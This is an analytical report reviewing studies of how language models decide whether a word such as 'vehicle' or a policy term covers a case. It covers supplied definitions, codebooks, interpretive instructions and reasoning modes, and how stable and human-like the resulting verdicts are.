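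One could treat the baby carrier as a counterexample and have the model revise the definition. *The Counterexample Game* (2026) studies this procedure, which philosophers have long used on concepts such as knowledge. One instance of a model proposes a definition, another looks for a counterexample, a third revises the definition, and the cycle repeats. The paper asks why revision should succeed for philosophers over long periods but not for models over shorter ones. For questions about whether a term covers a particular thing, revision would also add steps at which two runs could diverge.

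All of this assumes that the model's verdict follows from the definition it wrote first. But the prompt named the object, so the model may have written some definitions to fit a verdict it was already likely to give.

### Being able to define a word and being able to use it

Making the model define the word first also assumes that it can apply its definition. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt this in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, fails to produce rhyming words when asked to write in it, and then correctly judges that its own words do not rhyme. They name this kind of failure after Potemkin villages, the facades that supposedly hid the absence of real villages.

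Their argument starts from the way we test people. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and then write haikus that are wrong in the same way. Human misunderstandings are predictable enough that a few well-chosen questions can rule them out. To make this precise, they treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks each possible definition or example as valid or invalid. Let *f*\* be the correct interpretation and *H* the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions *S* such that, for every *f* in *H*,

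if *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for all *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

A correct definition is often enough to show that a person understands a concept. A model, however, may interpret the concept in a way no person would, so it can correctly answer every question that would establish understanding in a person and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding.

To see how often models can define a concept but fail to apply it, researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The researchers graded 211 of the 224 definitions (94.2%) as correct. They then showed the models examples and asked whether each one was an instance of the concept. The examples included lines from recent poetry competitions, cases written by economics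 PhD students, and posts, labeled by behavioral scientists, from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

When models had defined a concept correctly, they answered an average of about 27.5% of these questions about it wrong, compared with 50% for random guessing. This is equivalent to a "potemkin rate" of 0.55, because the error rate is doubled so that 1 means guessing. The models did worse, with error rates of about 40%, both at producing an example to a given specification and at editing an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept.

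A second test measured whether the models were self-consistent. Each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate query whether the text was an instance of that concept. The table converts both published scores to percentages.

| Model | Misclassified examples of a concept it had defined correctly | Disagreed with its own example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 32% |
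| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 30.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 6.5% |

How often models contradicted themselves (right-hand column) varies widely, while how often they misclassified examples (left-hand column) differs little. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model in the table, almost never contradicted itself but misclassified nearly a quarter of the examples, so a model can be very consistent and still apply a concept wrongly. It misclassified fewer examples than DeepSeek-V3, but the difference is within the margin of error, and it did worse than DeepSeek-V3 at editing. OpenAI's o3-mini, another reasoning model, contradicted itself only 1.5% of the time, but it was not among the seven models that classified the researchers' examples. Comparing the two columns is a little unfair,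 because a model that writes its own examples can stick to obvious ones, and the researchers' examples may have been harder.

A larger gap in the study is that it reports no error rate for people on the same questions. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people who understood these concepts would not make such mistakes, but they support this only with selected examples. Trained psychologists might well disagree about whether a Reddit post shows a particular bias. If they disagreed on a fifth of the posts, a model's 27% would look much less damning.

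The study is limited evidence about definition-first prompting for two more reasons. As described, its classification prompt contains the example and the question but not the model's definition. In definition-first prompting, the definition is already in the input when the model reaches its verdict, which might narrow the gap between the two. The study's framework also requires a single correct interpretation, *f*\*. A Shakespearean sonnet has something close to one, because anyone can check the rhyme scheme and meter. For the canoe, 45% of people say yes, so there may be no correct verdict.

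These models are also old, but the problem may persist in newer ones. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models would accept definitions of technical terms, some of them deliberately falsified. All the models missed the same 69 falsified definitions. Both reasoning models accepted another 78 that at least one non-reasoning model rejected. One of these described a standby component that takes over when a failure occurs, but left out that the failure has to be "in a primary element". Non-reasoning models read the definition more literally and flagged it as incomplete.

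The figure of 78 doesn't show that reasoning does harm overall, because it doesn't count the cases in which the reasoning models caught an error that the others missed. "At least one" is also an easy standard to meet, since a model can reject a definition by luck. But the researchers' explanation, that a model's confidence in a well-known definition can override its own analysis, is directly relevant to the canoe. A model that writes "machine" in its definition of "vehicle" may still judge the canoe by what it already associated with the word, in which case the written definition would have little effect on the verdict.

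## Giving the model a dictionary entry or a written rule to apply

When a user puts a definition in the prompt, the model no longer has to choose one itself. In the invented canoe example, the model answered yes in 59% of runs because it sometimes wrote a broad definition of "vehicle" and sometimes a narrow one. The rate becomes 95% if the user supplies the broad definition and 5% if the user supplies the narrow one. Either definition reduces the within-prompt variance from 0.24 to about 0.05, because repeated runs nearly always agree.

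But the user now chooses the definition, as the model used to. If many people ask about the canoe and six in ten happen to paste the broad definition, 59% of the answers will still be yes, even though each person will see the model answer consistently.

### Choosing the dictionary

Snell's trampoline pit counts as "landscaping" under one of Judge Newsom's two dictionary definitions but not under the other, which is limited to plant cover, so the choice of dictionary more or less decides the case.

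Even a single dictionary entry can leave a choice of definitions, because most entries list several senses. Webster's Third defines a vehicle as a means of carrying or transporting something, but also as an "agent of transmission". Under the second sense, a mosquito that spreads malaria is arguably a vehicle. A user can put one sense in the prompt, or include both and let the model choose.

Judges have long been able to choose when to cite a dictionary and how to read it. In *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, Tobia (2020) examined how American judges use founding-era dictionaries to interpret the Bill of Rights. Judges appointed by Republicans cite them more often to read "keep", "bear" and "arms" broadly, yet they read the definitions of "cruel" and "unusual" narrowly. Judges appointed by Democrats cite dictionaries less often and show the opposite pattern. Litigants can likewise choose a favorable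 dictionary as well as a favorable prompt, and the dictionary will look more respectable.

### The GPS device in the car

The words of a definition also need interpreting. In the dispute over the damaged GPS device, the policy covers "car accessories" in or on the car. That wording excludes the neighbor's fence and includes accessories that are in the car but not bolted to it, but it leaves open whether a GPS device is an accessory.

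Suppose the insurer defines "accessory" as follows: equipment that makes a car more useful but isn't necessary for driving it. A dashboard navigation unit fits this definition, but so do the driver's phone while it runs a map app and the driver's sunglasses on a sunny day. Adding "designed for use in a car" would exclude the phone and sunglasses, but it would still be unclear whether the definition covers a handheld GPS that the manufacturer sells for both driving and hiking.

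Each new definition settles some cases but introduces new words to argue about. In practice, no further definitions are needed once the remaining words are clear enough for the case at hand. Most claims reach that point quickly, but those that end up in court may never reach it. The models' direct answers to the 138 insurance scenarios were very unstable even though all the scenarios came with definitions, but these scenarios are close to a worst case.

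### People with nothing but a definition

Tobia ran several experiments to find out what people do when they have only a definition to go on. Some participants answered plain questions such as "Is a car a vehicle?" Others saw a dictionary definition of "vehicle", but the experiment presented it as the definition of a made-up word, "ailac", and asked whether a car was an ailac. The made-up word matters because anyone who sees "vehicle" above a definition can ignore the definition and answer from memory. (Another group saw evidence of how writers use the word, again disguised as "ailac".)

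The results differ a good deal between experiments. The last column of the table shows the odds of a yes (the chance of yes divided by the chance of no) for people judging the word itself, divided by the odds for people using a definition. A figure below 1 means that the definition widened the category.

| Experiment | What people judged | Participants, all groups | Odds of yes: word itself relative to definition |
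|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 candidate vehicles | 206 | 1.14, no clear difference |
| 3 | 25 candidate vehicles | 529 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 25 items for each of 10 terms | 2,835 | 2.05 with the full definition, about 1.3 with a shortened one |

The first experiment mostly used objects that nearly everyone calls vehicles, so a broad definition could cause few errors. For the third, Tobia added objects that he expected the definition to wrongly include, such as crutches, a baby carrier and a zip line. He recruited 96 American judges, 232 law students from Harvard, Yale and Columbia, and 201 people from Mechanical Turk. Giving participants the definition more than tripled the odds that they would call an object a vehicle, and legal training made little difference. Among the judges, 32% of those given the definition accepted crutches, compared with 8% of those given only the word, and most of those with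 the definition also accepted the baby carrier.

Judges, law students and the general public all split roughly evenly on whether a canoe is a vehicle, but nearly every judge who used the definition said it is. The definition made a borderline case easy, but its answer contradicts the judgment of about half of speakers. It also created new borderline cases. Most people find it easy to say that a zip line, a pogo stick and a drone aren't vehicles, but substantial numbers answered each way on whether they fit the definition.

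Judges relying on the definition were wrong about 30% of the time on average across the 25 objects, if the majority's judgment of the word itself is counted as correct. On one object, 97% of them were wrong.

But definitions don't always widen a category. The fourth experiment covered ten terms, including "weapon", "labor", "food" and "furniture", and used each term's first definition in Merriam-Webster's online dictionary. People judging the word itself said yes more often than those using the definition, possibly because someone who knows the word "food" has met it in thousands of settings that a one-line definition leaves out. Tobia's conclusion that broad dictionary definitions lead people to extensive interpretations therefore fits "vehicle" better than the ten terms together.

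Tobia spread the participants over four methods and ten terms, about 71 people for each combination, which is why the sample behind Engel and McAdams's percentages is small. Two of the methods used the same items, but one group saw the full definition with its examples and the other saw a "bare" version without them. For "vehicle", the bare version was "a means of carrying or transporting something", while the full one also mentioned planes, trains, motor vehicles and mechanized equipment. Over all ten terms, the odds of a yes were 1.55 times as high with the bare version. If 40% of answers were yes with the full definition, for instance, about 51% would be yes with the bare one and 58% among people judging the word itself. Both versions used the same dictionary and sense, so even pasting in the examples with the definition can change the result.

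Lee and Mouritsen object that Tobia's data ignore the context in which a term appears. Tobia accepts that context affects which reading is appropriate. For example, a ban on "any and all vehicles" suggests a broad reading, and a ban on "cars, trucks, and other vehicles" a narrower one. A dictionary entry in a prompt also lacks this context unless the user supplies the surrounding clause.

### Codebooks

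Social scientists have long written definitions for other people to apply. A codebook defines categories, such as kinds of protest or political violence, and gives the coders who read the texts rules for difficult cases. Models that replace those coders have to follow a supplied definition thousands of times.

Early results were mixed. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) tested open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on three real codebooks from political science. The models had trouble following the codebooks from the prompt alone, but improved substantially after further training on the task. *Scalable Qualitative Coding with LLMs* (2024) is more favorable to asking for reasoning, and says in its subtitle that chain of thought "matches human performance" in some interpretive coding tasks. Both main findings are about accuracy, and a model that matches human coders on average can still label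 the same text differently from one run to the next.

How much a definition helps also depends on the model. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025), adding definitions improved GPT-4's score on a hate-speech dataset by 9%, while the much smaller Mistral-7B's score improved tenfold. These results also measure performance, but they suggest that GPT-4 already had a workable idea of the categories, so a definition would add less and might have to override more of what the model had already learned.

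*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He and Brandt, 2026) measured both accuracy and consistency. Models read a text and chose the category that described what one political actor did to another. Given only the category names, four open-source models averaged a macro-F1 of 0.457. (F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and macro-F1 averages it over the categories, so rare ones count as much as common ones.) Given a full codebook of definitions, examples and rules for hard cases, they averaged 0.633.

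Reversing the order of the codebook's entries, while keeping all the labels and definitions the same, changed 21.2% of the predictions on a subset of 312 examples. The codebook made the models considerably more accurate, but they were still sensitive to the order of its entries, which shouldn't matter. Choosing among many categories gives a model more opportunities to change its answer than a yes-or-no question does, and a prompt with one definition has no order to reverse. But a dictionary entry with four numbered senses does have an order, and someone should check whether it affects the model's answers.

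### Instructions for reading a rule

Courts have another way to restrain interpretation. Besides defining words, they use canons, which are general instructions for reading legal texts, such as giving words their everyday meaning or assuming that a list is complete. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether such instructions make models agree more about whether a rule covers a case. (This is a different He.)

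Five open-weight models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, judged whether chatbot responses from real exchanges with users complied with 56 rules adapted from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. One rule was that a response must "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the cases.

The researchers took the five rules with the most disagreement and ran them on 5,000 exchanges, first with no guidance and then with each of 12 interpretive instructions. They measured disagreement by entropy. If *P*(*y*) is the share of the five models that gives verdict *y*, the entropy is

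*D* = −Σ *P*(*y*) log₂ *P*(*y*)

A unanimous panel scores 0, a 4–1 split scores 0.72, and a 3–2 split scores 0.97. The table shows the averages over all 5,000 exchanges.

| Rule, in short | No guidance | Best of 12 instructions | Worst of 12 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
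| Minimize assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Of the 60 combinations of rule and instruction, 55 had less disagreement than the same rule without guidance. He and colleagues conclude that interpretive instructions improve consistency, though the best instruction depends on the rule.

It is less clear that the content of the instructions reduced the disagreement. One instruction says that a term repeated in a rule should keep the same meaning throughout. Disagreement about the rule on assumptions fell from 0.59 to 0.48 with this instruction, even though that rule repeats no significant term for it to apply to. The guided prompts also included a warning, absent from the unguided prompt, that many rules contain ambiguities a judge must resolve. A control prompt with the warning but no instruction would show how much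 of the improvement came from the warning alone. The five rules tested were also the ones with the most disagreement under the unguided prompt, so almost any change to the prompt had a good chance of lowering it.

Guidance could also create disagreement where the models had agreed. For the rule about humanity's benefit, He and colleagues separated the exchanges on which the models had been unanimous from those on which they had not. With 11 of the 12 instructions, disagreement rose in the first group by at least as much, on average, as it fell in the second. Average disagreement across all exchanges still fell, because the models had been unanimous on only about one in seven.

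Agreement also doesn't settle which instruction to give. One instruction is to stick to the wording and use common dictionary definitions, and another is to serve the rule's purpose even if that means departing from the wording. The first reduced disagreement on all five rules and the second on four. But both often reversed the verdicts models had given without guidance, and the two can lead to opposite verdicts on the same exchange. With neither instruction, all five models leaned toward the broader reading.

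He and colleagues didn't compare the verdicts with human ones, so the study doesn't measure accuracy. It also doesn't measure within-prompt or between-prompt variation as this report defines them, since each model judged each case once per instruction, at temperature zero. Because the prompt didn't allow any explanation, the results concern disagreement between models that answer directly. The five models are also well behind current ones.

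### Rewriting the rule

The same researchers also tried changing the rules. They had one model judge cases under all 12 instructions, as if it were 12 interpreters, and had a smaller model rewrite the rule until the interpreters agreed. In one case this increased agreement but also weakened the rule. The requirement that a response "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty became a requirement that it not "promote or condone" them, and entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027.

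For example, interpreters can disagree about whether a cookie recipe violates the old rule, which required text to discourage torture. The recipe doesn't literally do that, but calling it a violation seems harsh. They agree that it complies with the new rule, because it plainly doesn't promote torture. Most of the seven people who reviewed this rewrite thought that it preserved the original meaning. But the meaning seems to have changed, since text that never mentions torture now satisfies a rule that used to require opposing it.

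One of the two rewriting methods kept whichever candidate produced the least disagreement. It turned a rule about minimizing long-term risks for humanity into a requirement that each response include a "safety-promoting song or rhyme". Interpreters with different approaches can easily agree on whether a response contains a song, but the new rule no longer matched the original. The reviewers gave this rewrite an average of −0.86, on a scale where −1 means that the meaning had changed significantly.

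### A model trained to apply policies

Content moderation is the most common practical use of supplied definitions. A platform writes a policy on harassment, for example, and a classifier decides which posts the policy covers. In October 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight reasoning models for this job. According to the *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), OpenAI trained them to reason from a policy the developer provides. The developer can change the policy without retraining the model, read the full chain of thought, and set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high.

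The published comparison measured accuracy. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger model scored 46.3% on OpenAI's internal test with multiple policies, against 43.2% for GPT-5. Both scores are below the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question, but guessing would score much lower if an answer counts only when it is right under several policies at once. A three-point lead on a company's own test is modest evidence that training a model to apply policies makes it better at doing so.

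Maginative also reports that, by OpenAI's own account, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labeled examples still outperform these models on complex tasks. This is consistent with the GPS problem, because thousands of decided cases can show what a platform counts as "harassment" even when its written policy only adds more words to interpret.

Accuracy figures can't show whether reasoning from a policy makes verdicts steadier. An easy way to test this is to give the model the same posts and policy at each effort setting, reword the question several times, and count how often the verdict changes.

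### One case, several dictionaries

Measuring how much a verdict depends on the definition requires changing the definition and keeping everything else fixed. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) comes close to this. It gave models the same texts with different definitions of hate speech, or with none, and had them answer only 1 or 0. The models mostly gave the same answers across three runs of each prompt. In the first part of the experiment, six of the nine outlying consistency scores came from prompts without a definition, and the paper implies that these were low scores. In the second part, definitions that contained an exception generally produced less consistent answers, perhaps because an exception gives the model one more thing to decide. These scores measure variation between runs of the same prompt.

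*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) uses a dictionary more directly. It studies a collection of documents in sixteen categories, and its prompts give a model the category names, generic dictionary definitions, or definitions that describe what the collection's annotators put in each category. The annotators' "budget" category, for example, includes check stubs and requests for campaign contributions, which a dictionary definition of "budget" would not suggest. The design can separate the effect of having any definition from the effect of having the right one, but it tests how well models match the annotators' labels.

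Neither study compares different dictionaries' entries for an everyday word, and such a test may not exist yet. It would be easy to build from Tobia's materials. The test could ask a model whether each of his 25 candidate vehicles is a vehicle, using the entries for "vehicle" in five dictionaries, each with and without its examples, and nine wordings of the question. That makes 2,250 prompts. Direct answering would need one query per prompt, while sampling a hundred chains of thought per prompt would need 225,000 queries in total.

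The variance would then split into three parts. If *p*(*d*, *v*) is the chance of a yes with definition *d* and wording *v*,

total variance = mean of *p*(*d*, *v*)[1 − *p*(*d*, *v*)] + mean over definitions of the variance across wordings + variance across definitions of the average rate

Suppose that half the users in the canoe example supply the broad definition, half supply the narrow one, and wording has no effect. The first part is then 0.0475, the second is zero and the third is 0.2025. The choice of definition accounts for 81% of the total, and no user would see its effect by repeating a query.

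The experiment should also include Tobia's trick of replacing the word "vehicle" with "ailac". If a model accepts the baby carrier as an ailac but rejects it as a vehicle under the same definition, its judgment about "vehicle" depends more on its existing associations with the word than on the definition.

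## What trained reasoning does to prompt sensitivity

A definition gives the model a criterion for applying a word, but it doesn't help the model handle the form of the question. A model may have a workable idea of what an "accessory" is and still answer "yes" when that idea implies "no", because the question contains a "not". Reasoning models seem to handle the form of a question better. In the most direct test on term-coverage questions, their answers were steadier but still did not fully match people's judgments.

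### GPT-5 with and without reasoning

Dawson Petersen, Abhishek Purushothama and Nathan Schneider ran that test in *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a follow-up to the study of nine wordings. They adapted the same insurance scenarios, collected new human judgments, and questioned GPT-5 with and without reasoning. Purushothama and colleagues summarize the follow-up in their own paper, reporting that GPT-5 with reasoning was "relatively robust" to changes in the prompt, but that its correlation with human judgment was "still lacking".

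That summary gives no figures, so it supports a claim about the direction of the effect but not its size. A "relatively robust" model could also still be sensitive to wording. With half of GPT-4's 31% flip rate, for example, it would change its judgment on about one pair of wordings in six.

The follow-up used fewer wordings than the original, so their counts of unanimous scenarios can't be compared directly. GPT-4's count rose from 5 to 92 when the researchers left out four wordings, so a shorter list alone could make GPT-5 look better. Comparing GPT-5 with itself, with different amounts of reasoning, avoids this problem and separates the effect of reasoning from other differences between a 2023 model and a 2025 one.

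*Sense and Sensitivity* reports in its subtitle that reasoning models can diverge from human "consensus", which suggests that the mismatch isn't confined to close cases. When people split almost evenly on whether a word applies to a canoe, a model that always says no hasn't made a clear mistake, although Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, warn against replacing human annotators with reasoning models where disagreement matters. An answer that contradicts nearly everyone is harder to defend. If the model gives that answer under every wording, rewording the question won't warn the user that something is wrong.

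GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and OpenAI has released several newer models since. The comparisons with newer models described below all concern other tasks.

### Undoing a "not"

There is a simple reason to expect reasoning to help with awkward questions. Take the most convoluted of the nine wordings, which asks whether the model disagrees with the statement "John is not covered". A chain of thought can deal with it in four steps:

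1. The statement is that the policy doesn't cover John.
2. To disagree with that is to hold that the policy does cover him. So the question comes down to "Is John covered?"
3. Does the policy cover John? Suppose the model decides that it does.
4. Then the statement is false, the model disagrees with it, and the answer is "yes".

Only step 3 concerns what the words in the policy mean, and it is the same for all nine wordings. The other steps keep track of which answer means that the policy covers John. Each "not" or "disagree" reverses this, so the answer is "no" for a wording with one of them and "yes" for a wording with two.

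When a model answers directly, it has to do both the bookkeeping and the judging while computing a single token. A chain of thought lets it write down the result of step 2, which then becomes part of the input for step 3. This should also help with multiple choice. If the model first decides that the policy covers John and only then looks for the matching letter, its answer should depend less on whether "covered" is option A or option B.

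The instruction-tuned Llama with 70 billion parameters could mishandle negation badly when it answered directly. When asked "Is John not covered?" or whether it disagreed that John was not covered, the model gave "covered" less probability the more participants thought that the policy covered the claim. In one case, this inverse relation accounted for 18% of the variation in the human responses.

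A model that didn't use the facts of the claims would show no relation. The Llama model had apparently extracted some information about which claims the policy covered, but linked it to the wrong word. Purushothama and colleagues call this "answering the wrong question" and found that it appeared unpredictably across models, wordings and scenarios.

The same model had a different problem when asked whether it agreed that John was not covered. Its probabilities still followed people's judgments to some extent (*R*² was 0.26), but nearly all its verdicts were "not covered", possibly because the question invites agreement. Purushothama and colleagues cite earlier findings that prompts which openly ask for agreement can influence a model's output. Restating the question as "Is John covered?" avoids inviting agreement, although the original question stays in the input and may still influence the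 answer.

### How much the bookkeeping matters

A little algebra shows where this kind of repair should help. Let *q* be the chance that the model judges the policy to cover the claim, and let *e* be the chance that it gets the bookkeeping wrong and outputs the opposite of its judgment. A "covered" verdict then comes about either through a judgment of "covered" and correct bookkeeping, or through a judgment of "not covered" and a slip:

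*p* = *q*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *q*)*e*

which rearranges to

*p* − ½ = (*q* − ½)(1 − 2*e*)

If the model never slips, *p* equals *q*. If it slips half the time, *p* is one half whatever its judgment. If it slips more than half the time, its verdicts usually contradict its judgment, as the Llama model's did.

In the table, an invented model slips 2% of the time on a plain question and 60% of the time on the question containing "disagree" and "not". Reasoning lowers the second rate to 2%, the same as the first, and does not change *q*.

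| Invented case | Chance of judging "covered" (*q*) | Verdict "covered", plain question | Verdict "covered", "disagree" and "not" | Either question, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear claim | 90% | 88% | 42% | 88% |
| Borderline claim | 55% | 55% | 49% | 55% |

Reasoning closes a gap of 46 percentage points on the clear claim but a gap of only 6 on the borderline one. This is because reversing an answer that was close to a coin toss leaves it close to a coin toss. So if restating the question is the main thing that reasoning contributes, it should do the most good on cases that were never really in dispute. On the borderline claim, two runs of the same question would still disagree about half the time. (Purushothama and colleagues mention a study by Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme in which commercial models with a reasoning step predicted different winners of a lawsuit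 from the same prompt.)

The model in the table is too simple, at least in assuming that reasoning doesn't change how likely the language model is to judge the claim as covered. A real chain of thought may well settle on a criterion and push that probability toward 0 or 1. Better tracking of negation and reversal should lower the flip rate mostly on negated or reversed questions about clear cases, while a change in the judgment itself should also affect answers to plainly worded questions.

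Mistakes in converting a judgment into the required answer, such as mishandling a "not", could account for a good deal of the instability in direct answers. Across the 15 models that Purushothama and colleagues tested, 5,974 verdicts went against the majority of the same model's verdicts on the same scenario. (The paper prints a total of 4,975, but its rows add up to 5,974.) The four yes-or-no wordings with a "not" or a "disagree" produced 62% of these verdicts, though they make up only 44% of the nine wordings. The two multiple-choice questions produced 22%, and the other three wordings produced 16%.

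These shares are only a rough guide, because if a model mishandles five of the nine wordings, the majority verdict is wrong and the correct verdicts look like the exceptions. GPT-4 was still inconsistent on a third of the scenarios without the four most troublesome wordings, which suggests that its inconsistency had other causes too.

A user can get much of the benefit of reasoning by asking a plain question. "Is John covered, yes or no?" contains no reversal, and its answers went against the majority in 9% of cases, less often than with any other wording. Reasoning helps more when someone else controls the phrasing. A litigant who tries different prompts to get a favorable answer would find it harder to do so by adding a "not". Many rules also contain reversals, such as "unless" and "except".

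### Paint from an internal source

Restating the prompt leads the model to the plain question but doesn't settle the answer. For example, in the case of the sculptor's cracked bathtub, GPT-4 favored coverage and most people didn't.

The policy covered water from an internal source, and the prompt instructed GPT-4 to consider how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source". A bathtub on the second floor is inside the house, so the claim seems covered on that point. But the tub held paint, which participants were presumably reluctant to call "water", so the prompt had directed GPT-4's attention to the wrong part of the sentence.

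A reasoning model could interpret every "not" and "disagree" correctly, reduce all nine wordings to "Is a bathtub an internal source?", and conclude each time that the policy covers the claim. Its flip rate would be zero, but it would disagree with more than four out of five people every time, since the instruction about "internal source" is the same in all nine wordings.

Reasoning could also have the opposite effect. A model that copies out the whole definition before applying it may account for the word "water", which it might overlook in a direct answer. It would still have to determine whether an insurance policy that mentions water extends to paint, and the grammar of the question doesn't help with that. A chain of thought can fluently support either the reading that the policy is about leaks and the liquid hardly matters, or the reading that an insurer who wrote "water" meant water.

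So a finding of robustness without close human agreement, as in GPT-5's case, isn't surprising.

### Thinking mode and moral verdicts

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, made a similar comparison with newer models, but on moral judgment instead of word meaning. He gave 100 scenarios to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The scenarios ranged from trolley problems, in which someone can save several people by sacrificing one, to dilemmas about predictive policing and gene editing. Each model answered each scenario three times with reasoning on and three times with it off, with all other settings unchanged.

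Twenty of the scenarios formed ten pairs, each describing one situation in two ways. The table shows the number of pairs in which each model gave both descriptions the same verdict, and how often turning on reasoning changed the majority verdict across all the scenarios.

| Model | Average reasoning tokens per answer | Consistent pairs, instant mode | Consistent pairs, thinking mode | Verdicts changed by thinking |
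|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 10 | 9 | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 9 | 9 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 9 | 9 | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 10 | 9 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 10 | 10 | 9% |

In total, the models were consistent on 48 of 50 pairs in instant mode and 46 of 50 in thinking mode. A difference of two pairs is not evidence that reasoning does harm. The test also couldn't have shown much benefit from reasoning, because the models were already consistent on nearly every pair in instant mode. Ten pairs are also too few to measure a flip rate precisely.

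The experiment also used the same question and structured answer format in every prompt, so models had little need for reasoning to work out what was being asked. The format included a verdict in words, a binary judgment and several other fields, and the paired versions differed in how they described the situation. If reasoning stabilizes verdicts mainly by helping models interpret the question, this experiment would mostly miss that effect.

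The amount of "thinking" also differed greatly between models. Claude's 33 tokens come to perhaps two dozen words, while Qwen wrote the equivalent of a few pages. With so little reasoning, it is unsurprising that only 1% of Claude's verdicts changed. Gemini's instant mode used the lowest available reasoning setting, which did not turn reasoning off completely, so its result compares minimal reasoning with low reasoning.

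Some of the changed verdicts are probably noise. Within a single mode, a model's three answers disagreed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and setting. Taking the majority of three removes some of this noise, but when a model's answers to a scenario vary, a second set of three can easily have a different majority.

Reasoning had more room to improve consistency in a further 30 scenarios, made up of ten situations in three versions each. The versions differed only in demographic details, such as a person's nationality, religion or age. DeepSeek's verdict varied within three of the ten sets in instant mode, but within only one in thinking mode. GPT-5.5 went from two sets to one, while Claude and Gemini stayed at one. Madur reports that three of the five models improved and none got worse.

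These versions change the content, so they aren't strictly prompt variants. Some of the details, such as a criminal record, could reasonably affect a moral judgment. Still, the result weakly suggests that reasoning helps a model set aside incidental features of a case as well as those of a question, though the evidence is a change of one or two sets per model.

### When different models reason

If reasoning led models toward the correct reading of a case, different models should agree more once they reason. Madur measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

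α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The five models had an alpha of 0.78 in instant mode and 0.79 in thinking mode, so reasoning made practically no difference overall.

Madur then looked separately at the 21 scenarios on which the models had disagreed in instant mode. On these, the average number of model pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten when the models reasoned. Agreement improved on ten scenarios, worsened on four and stayed the same on seven. Madur treats this result cautiously because it isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests he ran.

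A more basic reason for caution is that he selected the 21 scenarios because the models disagreed about them in instant mode. Some of that disagreement was chance, so even a second round in instant mode would probably have shown more agreement. The models started with perfect agreement on the other 79 scenarios, so agreement there could only fall or stay the same. Since overall agreement hardly changed, it must have fallen on some of them. A rough calculation from the two alphas suggests that reasoning produced new disagreement on about five.

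The models also had to name the ethical framework behind each verdict, choosing from six options such as "utilitarian" (judging by consequences) and "deontological" (judging by duties). In every model, thinking mode changed this label more often than it changed the verdict, on 9% to 19% of scenarios. This doesn't prove that the labels are arbitrary, because a choice among six labels has more ways to change than a choice between two verdicts. But someone who went by the labels would overestimate how much the verdicts had changed.

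### Exceptions to exceptions

An insurance policy may exclude some kind of damage, restore cover for part of it through an exception, and then remove that cover again through a further condition. Each layer reverses the result, as a "not" does, so writing out the intermediate results should help here too.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on 11 construction-insurance cases built from such chains of exceptions. GPT-5.4, at low reasoning effort, got all 11 right. With so few cases, its true accuracy could be as low as about 74%. The result also measures accuracy under only one wording, so it doesn't show whether rephrasing the question would change GPT-5.4's answers.

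That figure has changed, which is a reason for caution when comparing reasoning settings. Earlier versions of the paper reported that GPT-5.4 scored 7 out of 11 at low effort. The four failures did not recur in a rerun that explicitly requested and recorded the setting, and no saved script could reproduce them. The paper has withdrawn its original claim about reasoning effort.

An earlier result for GPT-5.3 was wrong for a different reason. The test software had cut off some responses before the model produced a visible answer, then counted them as errors. This can easily happen with reasoning models, because a long chain of thought can reach the output limit before the model answers. The mistake could be especially misleading in a study of prompt sensitivity. Convoluted questions may well lead to longer chains, so the software would cut off more of the answers to them, and the model would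 look sensitive to phrasing when it had only reached the output limit.

Results from constitutional law are less encouraging. *Too Fast, Too Shallow* (2026) tested 19 models, including some reasoning models, in 196,000 evaluations of constitutional reasoning. The models labeled fewer than 70% correctly, and logically irrelevant features of the reasoning heavily influenced their labels. The open-weight reasoning models did worse than some medium-sized models without trained reasoning.

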